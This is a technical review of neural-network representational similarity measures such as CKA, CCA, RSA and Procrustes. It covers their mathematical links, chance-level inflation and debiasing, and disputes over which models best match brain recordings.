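A measure that exactly ignores both rotations and the gain of each separate unit must also ignore every invertible linear map, because any invertible matrix is a rotation, followed by a separate rescaling of each axis, followed by another rotation. Neuroscientists would have a use for a measure that ignored only rotations and gains, since electrodes often differ in gain. A measure can reduce the effect of unequal scale by degrees, but it cannot be exactly invariant to rotations and gains alone.

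A measure could ignore every invertible map, including nonlinear ones, as mutual information does. Kornblith and colleagues reject this because some networks are invertible from end to end. In such a network, the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the input, so it can't distinguish the first layer from the last.

### Measures that turn out to be the same

Other results shorten the list. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, derived the link between CKA and centred RSA mentioned earlier. The algebra takes three lines. Let $K_{ij}$ be the dot product of inputs *i* and *j*. The squared distance between them is

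$$D_{ij}=K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}$$

Centring subtracts the row and column means from the table. The first term is constant along each row and the second along each column, so both vanish, leaving −2 times the centred table of dot products. Taking the cosine between two such tables cancels the factor of −2, so linear CKA equals centred RSA with squared Euclidean distances and a cosine comparison. In the example with 32 pictures, the uncentred cosine between the distance tables of A and B is 0.82. Centring lowers it to 0.59, which is their CKA.

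The equivalence between RSA and linear CKA depends on centring and on how the lists of distances are compared. Suppose one network places the cat at 1, the dog at −1 and the truck at 0 along a single line, and another places the cat and the dog together at 1 and the truck at −2. The squared distances for cat–dog, cat–truck and dog–truck are 4, 1, 1 in the first network and 0, 9, 9 in the second. Linear CKA is zero. The cosine similarity between the two lists, without centring, is 1/3. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, notes that three points in a plane can never score lower, which is an argument for centring. The rank correlation between the lists, the usual choice in RSA, is −1. Williams leaves rank correlations aside as hard to analyse, so the most familiar version of RSA remains a separate measure.

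Two families in the survey are similarly linked. Procrustes rotates the units of one network onto those of another, while normalised Bures similarity compares two tables of input-by-input similarities without aligning units. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) showed that the two are dual, and that the Bures score is exactly the quantity *s* above, the cosine of the Procrustes angle. Because each score can be computed from the other, a study that reports both has not independently confirmed its result.

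### Similarity as agreement between decoders

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, found a way to derive CKA and CCA from the same question. Choose a target *z*, which assigns a number to each input, and train a linear decoder to read that number from the network's activity. The decoder's weights *w* maximise

$$\frac{1}{n}z^{\top}Xw-\frac{1}{2}\,w^{\top}G\,w,\qquad G=a\,C_X+b\,I$$

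where $C_X$ is the covariance matrix of the units. The first term rewards a readout that follows the target. The second is a cost, in which *a* penalises large output and *b* penalises large weights. Do the same for the second network, multiply the two decoded signals input by input, add up, and average over many random targets. After normalisation, the result is one of the familiar measures:

| Measure | Penalty on output, *a* | Penalty on weights, *b* |
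|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0 | any positive value |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 1 | 0 |

When *a* = 1 and *b* is positive, the penalty is the one used in ordinary ridge regression, and the average squared difference between the two decoded signals is GULP, a distance from another part of the literature. Varying the two penalties changes the measure gradually from CCA to CKA.

This explains the fourth power. If a target lies along a direction with variance $\lambda$, the decoder returns it multiplied by $\lambda/(a\lambda+b)$. With CCA's penalty, this factor is 1 for every direction, because the weights can be as large as necessary. With CKA's penalty, it is proportional to $\lambda$, the square of the signal's strength, because amplifying a weak signal takes large weights, which this penalty discourages. Multiplying the two networks' decoded signals turns the squares into a fourth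 power. In network A, a decoder under CKA's penalty returns the size of an object at a hundredth of the amplitude of the animal–vehicle distinction.

Procrustes doesn't fit the scheme exactly, but Harvey and colleagues proved bounds that relate it to the average difference between decoders. If the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised representations is small, their decoders must agree closely on average. Close average agreement guarantees a small Procrustes distance only if the difference between the two similarity tables is confined to a few dimensions. For example, the pair of networks with a thousand unshared weak directions has high average agreement under CKA's penalty but a Procrustes similarity near zero.

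The decoder view gives a CKA of 0.59 a meaning that can be checked, but it assumes that the targets are random numbers, uncorrelated across inputs. Two nearly identical photographs of the same cat are then as likely to receive opposite values as similar ones. Few tasks that an animal or a network has to solve have targets like these. Harvey and colleagues show how to replace the assumption with a chosen family of targets, which enters the formula as a weighting. If the only target is the size label, the decoders of A and B agree and those of A and C do not, regardless of the penalty. Much of the disagreement between CCA and CKA in the example came from averaging over targets other than the size label.

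### What the triangle inequality buys

To compare two models with one brain, a researcher only needs to rank the models. Someone comparing hundreds of networks usually wants to group or map them, which requires scores that behave like distances. Williams and colleagues point out that many common measures don't. Linear predictivity isn't even symmetric. In the running example, B predicts C with a score of 0.98, while C predicts B with a score of 0.33.

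CKA and CCA are symmetric, but subtracting their scores from 1 to get distances can break the triangle inequality. Suppose network Y has a CKA of 0.87 with both X and Z, and X and Z have a CKA of 0.50 with each other. The distances are then 0.13, 0.13 and 0.50, so the direct route from X to Z is almost twice as long as the detour through Y. A clustering program might put X and Z in one group because each is close to Y, although they are far from each other. Taking the arccosine of the score instead restores the triangle inequality, and the three distances become about 30, 30 and 60 degrees.

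Williams and colleagues found such violations in real data. They compared activity in 48 regions of the mouse brain during a film (1,128 pairs). At least one violation occurred in 17 pairs when the distance was one minus a regularised average correlation, and in 14 with rank-correlation RSA. About 10 per cent of sampled pairs of artificial networks from a public collection had a violation when compared at their first layer. On the mouse data, switching to the repaired distance noticeably changed the family tree of brain regions, although the two trees were still about 85 per cent similar.

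They also give a general method for building metrics, which is to choose a set of permitted alignments and take the smallest distance that any of them achieves. The result is a metric if every alignment preserves distances and the set also contains the inverse of each alignment and the combination of any two. Rotations meet these conditions, but stretches don't because they change distances. Rescaling each network's responses to have equal variance in all directions before rotating them makes the measure ignore stretches too, and gives a metric version of CCA. Rescaling only part of the way gives a continuous range of metrics from CCA to Procrustes.

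If a measure is a true distance, one can represent each network as a point in Euclidean space and apply standard statistical tools. About twenty dimensions were enough to keep 95 per cent of the distances between mouse brain regions within roughly 5 per cent of their original values. Williams and colleagues used these points to predict each region's rank in the anatomical hierarchy.

CKA has another metric counterpart, which is the distance between the two centred similarity tables without normalisation. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, recommend it because researchers can estimate it without bias from limited recordings, but they say they are not arguing for a general preference.

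Requiring a measure to be a metric does not settle whether B or C is closer to A. Taking the arccosine preserves each measure's ranking of pairs, so the metric versions of CCA and CKA still disagree, though both satisfy the triangle inequality. With CCA, the distance from A is 0 degrees for B and 71 degrees for C. With CKA, it is 54 degrees for B and 1 degree for C.

### Keeping the tuning of single units

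Every measure in the running example except PWCCA ignores rotation, so it can miss changes in what individual units respond to. In A, one unit responds to animals and another to size. Rotating these two by 45 degrees makes both respond mainly to animals, one with a slight preference for large objects and the other for small ones. CCA, CKA and Procrustes all score the result as a perfect match with the original. A neuroscientist who wants to know whether two brains contain the same kinds of cell would consider this a failure.

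The obvious remedy is to permit reordering of the units but no other rotation, and to pair each unit with its best partner one to one. This only works if both networks have the same number of units. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, extend it to unequal sizes by letting units split. Each of the $N_x$ units in the first network has a share of $1/N_x$ to send out, and each of the $N_y$ units in the second has room for $1/N_y$. The soft matching distance is the cheapest way to ship everything:

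$$d(X,Y)=\sqrt{\min_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\|x_i-y_j\|^2}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the amount that unit *i* sends to unit *j*, and the formula weights each amount by the squared distance between the two units' responses. This is a standard distance from optimal transport theory, so it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. A companion score averages the correlations of matched units. It is 0.70 for A and its rotated copy because the size unit no longer has a close match.

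Soft matching requires every unit to receive its full share, so units without a counterpart lower the score. An older approach gives each unit in the first network its best match in the second, even if other units already use that match. Suppose two three-unit networks have nothing in common, and a third network contains all six of their units. The older approach matches each small network perfectly to the large one, so a wide enough network looks similar to everything. Soft matching scores each small network at only 0.5 against the large one, because half of the large network's units have no counterpart in the small one.

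Khosla and Williams also found that the tuning of single units recurs more often than chance would predict in deep layers of artificial networks and in brains. This would not happen if the axes were arbitrary, so a measure that ignores rotation discards real information. It is unclear how much this information matters, because a linear readout can undo the rotation without loss.

### Which differences matter

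When the purpose is precise, we can often use mathematics to choose the measure. An engineer who plans to move a layer from one network to another, and can train a linear adapter between them, has little reason to care about stretches. If a brain area has to read its input through noise and with limited synaptic strength, weak signals are less useful, and a measure closer to CKA is appropriate. Testing a claim that two animals have the same cell types requires a measure that compares single units.

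The claim that one model is "more brain-like" than another doesn't come with a purpose that would settle which measure to use. Kornblith and colleagues concede that measuring similarity is an ill-defined problem, because it isn't clear which aspects of a representation a measure should focus on. A proof can't settle that choice or establish the facts it often depends on. For example, whether to discount small components depends on whether they carry signal or noise in the systems being compared. Kornblith and colleagues saw the large components recur across training runs, which favours discounting the rest. But in recordings from monkeys, Cloos, Li and colleagues found that small components can carry information the animal needs for its task.

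## Scores produced by chance, sample size and optimisation

The networks in the last example had known directions and were given every combination of properties, but in practice researchers have only a sample of inputs. A score computed from a sample can be high even when two representations have nothing in common. If two layers of 1,000 units respond to 1,000 inputs with independent random noise, the standard linear CKA between them is about 0.5.

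### Chance similarity between unrelated representations

Let *X* and *Y* be *N* × *D* matrices, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, filled with independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Linear CKA divides $\|X^{\top}Y\|_F^2$ by $\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F$, so we need the typical size of the numerator and the denominator.

The matrix $X^{\top}Y$ has $D^2$ entries, one for each pair of units, and each entry is a sum of $N$ products of unrelated numbers. Each sum has mean zero and variance $N$, so the squared entries add up to about $ND^2$.

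The matrix $X^{\top}X$ has *D* diagonal entries, which compare each unit with itself. They are sums of *N* squares, so each is close to *N* and its square is close to $N^2$. The remaining entries, roughly $D^2$ of them, behave like those of $X^{\top}Y$ and have an average square of *N*. The total is $DN^2+ND^2$, or $ND(N+D)$. The total for $Y^{\top}Y$ is the same, and so is the denominator, which is the square root of the product of the two totals. This gives

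$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{ND^2}{ND(N+D)}=\frac{D}{N+D}$$

| Inputs, *N* | Units, *D* | Linear CKA between noise and noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 25,088 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.99 |

The third row has the same shape as the image layer described earlier. Kornblith and colleagues recommended CKA partly because CCA fails when a layer has more units than there are inputs, but the standard way of computing CKA is also least reliable in that case.

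In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) derive the exact expectation of the numerator and confirm the inflation in simulations with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 units. This inflation is a particular problem when comparing models of different sizes. Larger models usually have wider layers, so their scores on a fixed set of inputs rise even if the models are no more alike.

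Real layers have lower chance levels than those in the table, because most of the variance in their activity lies along a few directions. The same calculation holds with *D* replaced by an effective dimension, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the *i*-th principal direction. For 1,000 inputs, a layer with 10,000 units but an effective dimension of 50 has a chance level of about 50/1,050, or 0.05.

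Width also inflates the score when two networks are related. Gröger and colleagues consider two networks whose corresponding units correlate at $\rho$ because they share a signal. With unlimited inputs, the CKA is $\rho^2$. With *N* inputs, counting entries as before gives about $(\rho^2N+D)/(N+D)$. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the true value is 0.25, but with 1,000 inputs the score is 0.63 for layers of 1,000 units and 0.93 for layers of 10,000.

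The chance level of mutual nearest neighbours does not depend on width. If the two representations are unrelated, an input's *k* neighbours in *Y* are a random draw from the other *N* − 1 inputs. Each of its neighbours in *X* therefore has a probability of *k*/(*N* − 1) of being among them, which is also the expected score. With *k* = 10 and 1,024 inputs, this is just under 0.01. Huh and colleagues used these values and found a match of 0.16 between language and vision models. Their score was about sixteen times the chance level for a single pair of layers, although it looks low next to a CKA of 0.5, which can be no better than chance.

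In the simulations by Gröger and colleagues, Procrustes similarity rose with width much as CKA did, and PWCCA approached its maximum once there were about as many units as inputs. Rank-correlation RSA stayed near zero. Its list of distances leaves out comparisons of an input with itself, and the correlation subtracts each list's average.

The number of inputs needed also depends on how local the measure is. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared models on 1 to 40 pictures from each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard image collection. Scores from most versions of CKA stabilised by 10,000 pictures. The version with a narrow RBF kernel needed 30,000, because it depends more on the details of particular pictures.

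### Removing the bias from CKA

The inflation comes from the diagonals of *K* and *L*, the tables of similarities between inputs. CKA's numerator multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the products. For unrelated noise, the products for pairs of different inputs average about zero. But each input's similarity to itself is about *D* in both tables, so the *N* diagonal products add up to about $ND^2$, which is the whole expected numerator.

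The unbiased estimator therefore sets the diagonals to zero, which gives the tables $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and computes

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u=\frac{1}{N(N-3)}\left[\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}+\frac{\big(\sum_i k_i\big)\big(\sum_i l_i\big)}{(N-1)(N-2)}-\frac{2\sum_i k_i l_i}{N-2}\right]$$

where $k_i$ and $l_i$ are the sums of the *i*-th rows of $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$. The first term adds up the products for pairs of different inputs. The other two replace the usual centring, which would bring the diagonals back in. The alternative that centres first and then drops the diagonal keeps a small bias, which shrinks as $1/N^2$ instead of the usual $1/N$, as Cloos and colleagues note in their register of code.

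Debiased CKA uses $\mathrm{HSIC}_u$ in both the numerator and the denominator. A ratio of unbiased estimates is not exactly unbiased, and the score can fall slightly below zero, but the large effect of width disappears. In the example with a true value of 0.25, debiased CKA is about 0.25 for both layer sizes.

The correction matters most when *N* is small. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, used the zero-diagonal estimator to compute CKA in small batches, because storing the activity of large networks for a whole dataset takes too much memory. *N* is also small in brain recordings, because an experiment can show an animal or a person only a limited number of pictures. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that brain data typically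 have many more columns than rows, and that researchers kept publishing results with the biased version after 2019. They recommend using the debiased version with random and shuffled controls.

A debiased score estimates what CKA would be with unlimited inputs, but it does not measure how far the score from a particular sample might differ from that value by chance. It also does not account for the neurons in a region that the electrodes miss. The debiasing formula applies only to CKA, not to Procrustes or PWCCA, and it does not correct for a researcher choosing the best of many scores.

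### Calibration by shuffling

Chance calibration works for any measure, because it estimates the chance level from the data themselves. If the rows of *Y* are shuffled, each input in *X* is paired with the response to some other input. Both representations keep their own geometry, their width and any outliers, and only the correspondence between them is lost. Gröger and colleagues proceed as follows:

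1. Compute the score for the correctly paired representations.
2. Shuffle the rows of *Y* at random and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in one list, in order of size, and find the value $\tau$ that marks off the top 5 per cent. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of the 201 scores.
4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by 201. This is the *p*-value.
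5. Rescale the real score *s* so that $\tau$ becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1, and set anything below $\tau$ to 0:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

In the example with 1,000 units, *s* is 0.63 and $\tau$ is just over 0.50, so the calibrated score is about 0.25. With 10,000 units, *s* is 0.93 and $\tau$ is about 0.91, so the calibrated score is again about 0.25. Calibration and debiasing agree in this example because they remove the same inflation. Gröger and colleagues also found close agreement in their simulations, and they checked that real networks need the correction. Among vision models that differed mainly in width and were tested on the same 1,024 pictures, $\tau$ rose with the combined width of the pair (a correlation of 0.88).

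A study that reports the best match among many layers needs a further correction. Comparing a 12-layer model with a 24-layer model gives 288 pairs of layers. Even if the models are unrelated, the highest of the 288 scores will be well above the average, and deeper models have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected maximum exceeds the average by at most a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$, where *M* is the number of pairs and $\sigma$ describes how much chance scores vary.

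Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum does not solve this. About 14 of the 288 pairs would pass a 5 per cent threshold by chance. The shuffled data have to go through the whole procedure instead:

1. Draw one shuffle and apply it to every layer of the second model, so that the relations between its layers stay intact.
2. Compute the scores for all 288 pairs and keep only the highest.
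3. Repeat, and compare the real maximum with these shuffled maxima.

In simulations with unrelated models of 2 to 128 layers, the uncorrected maximum similarity score rose with depth, but the corrected one did not. The correction is still needed when the estimator is unbiased. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the best-layer score on unbiased CKA had a correlation of 0.65 with the language model's capability, and calibration reduced that correlation to −0.01.

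The method guarantees at most 5 per cent false positives only if the inputs are interchangeable under the hypothesis of no relationship. Neighbouring frames of a film are not interchangeable, and neither are ten photographs of the same object. Such data need restricted shuffles, such as moving whole blocks of frames. Beating chance is also easy. All 204 pairs of models did so on both CKA and nearest neighbours, and most had the lowest *p*-value that 500 shuffles allow.

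### Lowering CKA without changing the function

The faults described so far come from having too few inputs or making too many comparisons. Other faults are properties of the quantity being estimated, so they would remain even with unlimited inputs and a perfect estimator.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when some of the inputs in a representation move together. Take a representation *X*, copy it, and shift all the inputs in the copy except a subset *S* by a distance *c* in one direction. As *c* grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

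$$\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}\cdot\sqrt{r}$$

where *f* is the share of inputs in *S*, $\bar x_S$ is their average position in the centred original, $\overline{\|x\|^2}$ is the average squared length of a row, and *r* is the effective dimension defined above. The limit is usually small, since the large shift eventually outweighs everything else in the copy's similarity table. The table then records little more than which inputs moved.

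The formula also covers a single outlier. With 10,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 100, moving one input from a typical distance to very far from the centre lowers CKA to about 0.001, although the other 9,999 inputs have not moved relative to one another. By the same reasoning, the normalised Procrustes similarity falls to about 0.01. Mutual nearest neighbours barely changes, because the move affects only the outlier and the few inputs that had it as a neighbour.

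Davari and colleagues tested this on a nine-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They took the last hidden layer's responses to 10,000 training images and found the flat boundaries that best separate the classes. They then moved the responses to one class further away without crossing any boundary. CKA between the old and new responses dropped to nearly 0, but the same linear classifier still classified both sets with over 90 per cent accuracy. Moving the response to a single image could also lower CKA, but it had to be moved much further.

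These shifts were made by hand after training. In another experiment, Davari and colleagues retrained the network itself to produce chosen CKA scores. Researchers often draw a map of the CKA between every pair of layers in a network, which normally shows that early and late layers differ. The retraining aimed to match a target map while keeping the network's outputs close to the original ones. The program gave the map more weight as long as accuracy held up, and less when accuracy dropped. The original network classified 85.9 per cent of test images correctly.

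| Target | Accuracy, linear CKA | Accuracy, RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| First and last layers alike | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| All layers alike | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| All layers different | 85.4% | 84.3% |

They also trained the network to produce maps that looked like a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a sword, and a bow and arrow. The maps closely resembled their targets, and accuracy stayed between 85.3 and 85.7 per cent. Wide networks, whose maps normally have a distinctive block pattern, could be made to produce a narrow network's map with a loss of at most 0.6 percentage points in accuracy. In the network with all layers alike, training had moved part of one class far from everything else. This is the kind of shift that the theorem describes, although it was not an explicit aim of the training.

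Similar accuracy does not prove that the networks computed the same function, since they could misclassify different images, but the second training goal makes large differences unlikely. It is less clear how often such shifts in score happen unintentionally. Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter them, and that they do not mean to discredit CKA. They urge caution above all when a model's origin is unknown or uncontrolled. Caution matters in ownership tests, for example, because anyone who copies a model has a reason to lower its score. These experiments used image networks, so it is unclear how easily someone could disguise a language model this way.

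### High scores without the information

Davari and colleagues mostly made representations look different without much change in function. Cloos and colleagues, in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, produced high scores from data that lacked information present in the brain. They used five sets of electrode recordings from monkeys:

| Brain region | Neurons | What the decoder had to identify |
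|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal cortex | 727 | Whether the task concerned colour or motion |
| Frontal eye field | 1,220 | Whether the task concerned colour or motion |
| Motor cortex | 141 | Which of 8 directions the animal reached in |
| Inferotemporal cortex | 168 | Which of 8 kinds of object it saw |
| Early visual areas | 205 | Whether it saw a texture or noise |

For each set, they started with a matrix of random noise the same shape as the recordings and adjusted its entries step by step to raise one similarity score until it was close to 1. Along the way, they trained a linear decoder on the artificial data and measured how well it identified the variable in the last column.

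A high score does not guarantee that the artificial data contain the same information as the real recordings. For the frontal eye field, CKA and ordinary linear regression both came close to 1 by the end of the optimisation, but the decoder still did worse on the artificial data than on the real neurons. Researchers commonly test the regression on held-out conditions and penalise large weights, but this did not reliably help. At some penalty strengths, artificial data that scored near 1 still lacked some of the information.

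No single threshold for a good score worked either. Cloos and colleagues found the score at which decoding accuracy for the artificial data had risen 90 per cent of the way from chance to the accuracy for the real recordings. For the prefrontal recordings, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. It also varied between recordings on the same measure. With a Procrustes score rescaled so that 1 is perfect, it was about 0.5 for the prefrontal data and about 0.8 for the frontal eye field.

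The cause is the weighting by strength described in the previous section. As the score rises, the artificial data reproduce the largest components of the recordings first. CKA can be nearly perfect before the smaller components appear, whereas with Procrustes they appear at lower scores. This is not specific to brains. When Cloos and colleagues replaced the recordings with random numbers that had the same variance in each component, the components appeared at almost the same scores.

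They also optimised two measures at once to find which combinations of scores are possible. For the frontal eye field data, a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA score, but a high CKA score was compatible with a wide range of Procrustes scores. Similarly, a high Procrustes score implied a high score on unpenalised regression, but not the reverse. Procrustes is therefore the most demanding of the three measures, at least on these data.

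These results show that a high score can be misleading, but not how often it is, because nobody would propose a matrix of optimised noise as a model of the brain. It is also unclear why some of the artificial datasets allowed better decoding than the recordings they imitated, since removing the recordings' smallest components did not account for the difference. Still, a study that reports only a CKA of 0.95 between a model and a brain region has not ruled out that the model lacks a variable the animal was using.

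### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two networks can also score as similar because they were given the same pictures. If two photographs are nearly identical, almost any network will give nearly the same response to both, at least in its early layers. The similarity tables of two networks will therefore have similar values for such pairs, whatever the networks have learned. Davari and colleagues found high CKA between the early layers of a trained network, a network trained on random labels, and an untrained one, although the three networks' filters looked completely different.

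Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, treat the similarity of the inputs as a confounder. They compute a table $K_0$ of similarities between the raw inputs and subtract the best-fitting multiple of it from each network's table:

$$K'=K-\hat\alpha K_0$$

The coefficient $\hat\alpha$ minimises the squared remainder. CKA requires tables without negative eigenvalues, so any that result are removed before the score is computed as usual. RSA does not require this step.

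In their opening example, two image networks scrambled with random noise have a CKA of 0.99 in the first layer, while a pretrained network and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10 have a CKA of only 0.95. After the correction, the scores are 0.43 and 0.72, which is the expected order. The example used only 20 images and the standard estimator, so finite-sample bias could account for some of the 0.99.

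In a larger test, on the CIFAR-10 test set, Cui and colleagues compared a network trained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They measured how often the similarity of a pair was clearly higher than between random networks. Averaged over the blocks of layers, correction raised the share of such pairs from 24 to 50 per cent for CKA and from 2 to 25 per cent for RSA. In the third and fourth blocks, every pair passed this test with corrected CKA and none did with ordinary CKA. Beyond the fourth block, no pair passed with any version of the measures. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers really do differ, because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes of image.

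The correction made the largest difference when the inputs changed from one comparison to the next. Cui and colleagues trained a multilingual language model further on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, and measured how much each version had changed from the original. They expected a greater change for languages less like English, which dominated the original training data. The rank correlation between CKA and language similarity was −0.23 without the correction and 0.72 with it. In a test that used a single set of inputs and checked whether CKA tracked differences in accuracy on distorted images, the correction raised the correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

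Neither debiasing nor shuffling removes this effect. Debiasing corrects for having too few inputs, but similar photographs remain similar however many are used. Shuffling breaks the pairing between the two networks' responses to each photograph, so the shuffled baseline lacks the similarity due to the inputs as well as any other similarity, and two untrained networks can test as significantly similar. Gröger and colleagues obtained calibrated scores of zero for unrelated random networks that received the same inputs, but those inputs were random noise, which lacks the clusters of near-duplicates found in photographs. For real images, a comparison with untrained networks is a more relevant control.

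Whether to remove the input similarity depends on the question being asked. Cui and colleagues want a score that reflects what the networks do to their inputs, so they treat similarity already present in the pixels as a distraction. But a brain area may represent similar sights similarly because doing so is useful, and two areas that both do this really are alike in that respect. Cui and colleagues accept that some neuroscience applications should keep the structure of the inputs.

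## Published findings that change with the measure

Switching to another measure can overturn a published conclusion, and so can correcting a score for chance or for shared inputs. Two studies of the same topic may disagree for one of three reasons. They may be in real conflict, making incompatible claims about the same property of the same systems, so that at least one is wrong. They may address different questions, in which case both can be right. Or one result may be an artefact that disappears when researchers correct the procedure that produced it. The disputes over brain-like models and over converging representations include examples of each.

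### Which network is most like the brain?

Researchers often use linear predictivity to rank vision models by how well they match the brain, and the public leaderboard Brain-Score relies heavily on it. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites the finding that image classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy score higher on Brain-Score, until the trend levels off among the most accurate. A study that used RSA found that more complex models matched human brain activity less well. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) describes a behavioural test in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. A network's architecture and size made no difference to how well it predicted their choices, but its training data and training objective did.

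These studies differ in their models and their human or animal data as well as their measures, and a complex model is not necessarily an accurate one. Soni and colleagues made a more informative comparison in 2024 by applying several measures to one collection of models. *Contravariance Theory* gives the correlations between three of their sets of scores. The last column below estimates how often two measures rank a random pair of models in opposite orders. It equals arccos(*r*)/π, which is exact if the scores follow a joint normal distribution.

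| Measures | Correlation across models, *r* | Pairs of models in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression and RSA | 0.73 | 24% |
| Ridge regression and CKA | 0.67 | 27% |
| RSA and CKA | 0.64 | 28% |

Two unrelated measures would reverse half of the pairs, so this disagreement is moderate. Most reversals occur between models with similar scores, and rarely between a strong model and a weak one, so it is hard to say which of several good models is best. Gröger and colleagues cite Soni and colleagues as evidence that the choice of measure can profoundly change conclusions about which models best match the brain.

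The lowest correlation in the table is between RSA and CKA. The two are equivalent under some settings, so their disagreement must come from the settings used.

Cloos and colleagues used several similarity measures to compare recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, with two sets of brain recordings. For two baselines, they altered the recordings and scored the altered versions against the originals. The measures disagreed about which networks were closest to the brain, and even about whether the networks did better or worse than the baselines. A researcher using only one measure could have concluded that the models were good or poor, depending on which measure it was.

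### What regression and geometry each test

Much of this disagreement arises because the measures test different properties. Linear predictivity tests only whether a model contains the brain's signals, while RSA and CKA also depend on the relative strengths of those signals and on what else the model contains.

*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) measured how much these proportions matter by comparing nine networks with human inferotemporal cortex, the object area mentioned earlier. Trained networks accounted for 57 per cent more of the explainable variance than untrained ones. Fitting the networks' features to the brain data improved the match by a further 124 per cent. The networks evidently had many of the right features, but training on object recognition had not produced them in the same proportions as in the brain.

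Whether the proportions should count depends on their source. *Contravariance Theory* proves that a good linear match does not guarantee a good RSA score, even when both systems have learned the same hard task, because the task leaves part of the geometry unconstrained. Once that part is removed, RSA has a simple positive relationship with ridge regression. A low RSA score can therefore mean that a model lacks something the brain needs for the task, or only that it differs from the brain in ways irrelevant to the task.

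The rise on Brain-Score and the fall in the RSA study are therefore compatible, because a model can acquire more of the brain's signals while its overall geometry becomes less like the brain's. They conflict only if each side claims that its own measure defines similarity to the brain.

Some researchers reject regression as a definition of similarity. Williams warns in The Transmitter against conflating predictive accuracy with similarity, because a network may predict brain recordings even when the recordings don't predict the network. *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, an opinion piece, opens with a case where the most predictive models contradicted key properties of the neural circuit. It argues that the field adopted predictivity as a proxy for model quality without agreeing on what makes a model good.

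Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, think that accurate prediction and the right mechanism need not conflict. They would decide how flexible the mapping between a model and a brain may be by comparing animals with each other. A researcher finds the strictest set of functions that still maps one animal's responses accurately onto another's, then allows only those functions when mapping the model to the brain and the brain to the model. For example, if two monkeys match without arbitrary stretching, a model that needs stretching to match a monkey differs from it in a way that the other monkey does not. Researchers can then base the choice of mapping on a measurement instead of taste, although the appropriate set of functions may vary between brain regions and recording methods.

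### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, also use other brains as the standard, but leave the measure to the researcher. The full test requires a model to match both behaviour and internal activity. For internal activity it works as follows:

1. Present the same inputs to several animals or people and to the model.
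2. Compute the distance between every two brains, and between the model and each brain, with the same measure. Correct both sets of distances for noise in the recordings.
3. Test whether the two sets could come from one distribution. The model passes if the test finds no significant difference and the model is not systematically further from the brains than they are from each other.

On common tests of macaque inferotemporal cortex and human vision, the best models' predictions reach about 90 per cent of the level at which one individual predicts another. Models of the mouse visual cortex do nearly as well. Models of the primate dorsomedial frontal cortex fall far short of this level, and RSA on scans of the human auditory cortex also shows a clear gap. Small differences between good vision models on the older tests may mean little, because there is hardly any room left for improvement.

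The test makes scores on different measures easier to interpret. A regression score of 0.60 is nearly as high as possible if two brains score 0.65 with each other, but an RSA score of 0.30 is poor if two brains score 0.80. The test cannot change how a given measure ranks models, because every model faces the same limit on that measure. A model can also pass on regression and fail on RSA. Feather and colleagues accept this because they think each measure defines a test of a different aspect of similarity to the brain.

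A practical weakness is that most experiments use few animals. Three monkeys give three distances between brains and three between the model and a brain. A two-sided rank test on three values against three can't produce a *p*-value below 0.10, so no model could fail it at the usual 5 per cent level. The result would then depend entirely on how the researcher judges "systematically further". Feather and colleagues reply that such leniency is a limitation of the data, and they suggest measuring how agreement between animals grows with more neurons, inputs and repetitions.

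### Do networks converge as they grow?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is Huh and colleagues' claim that capable networks are converging. *From Plato to Aristotle* points out that in the idealised version, two networks would agree on every distance between inputs. The evidence from language and vision was weaker, because it came from mutual nearest neighbours, a measure that ignores how far apart the neighbours are.

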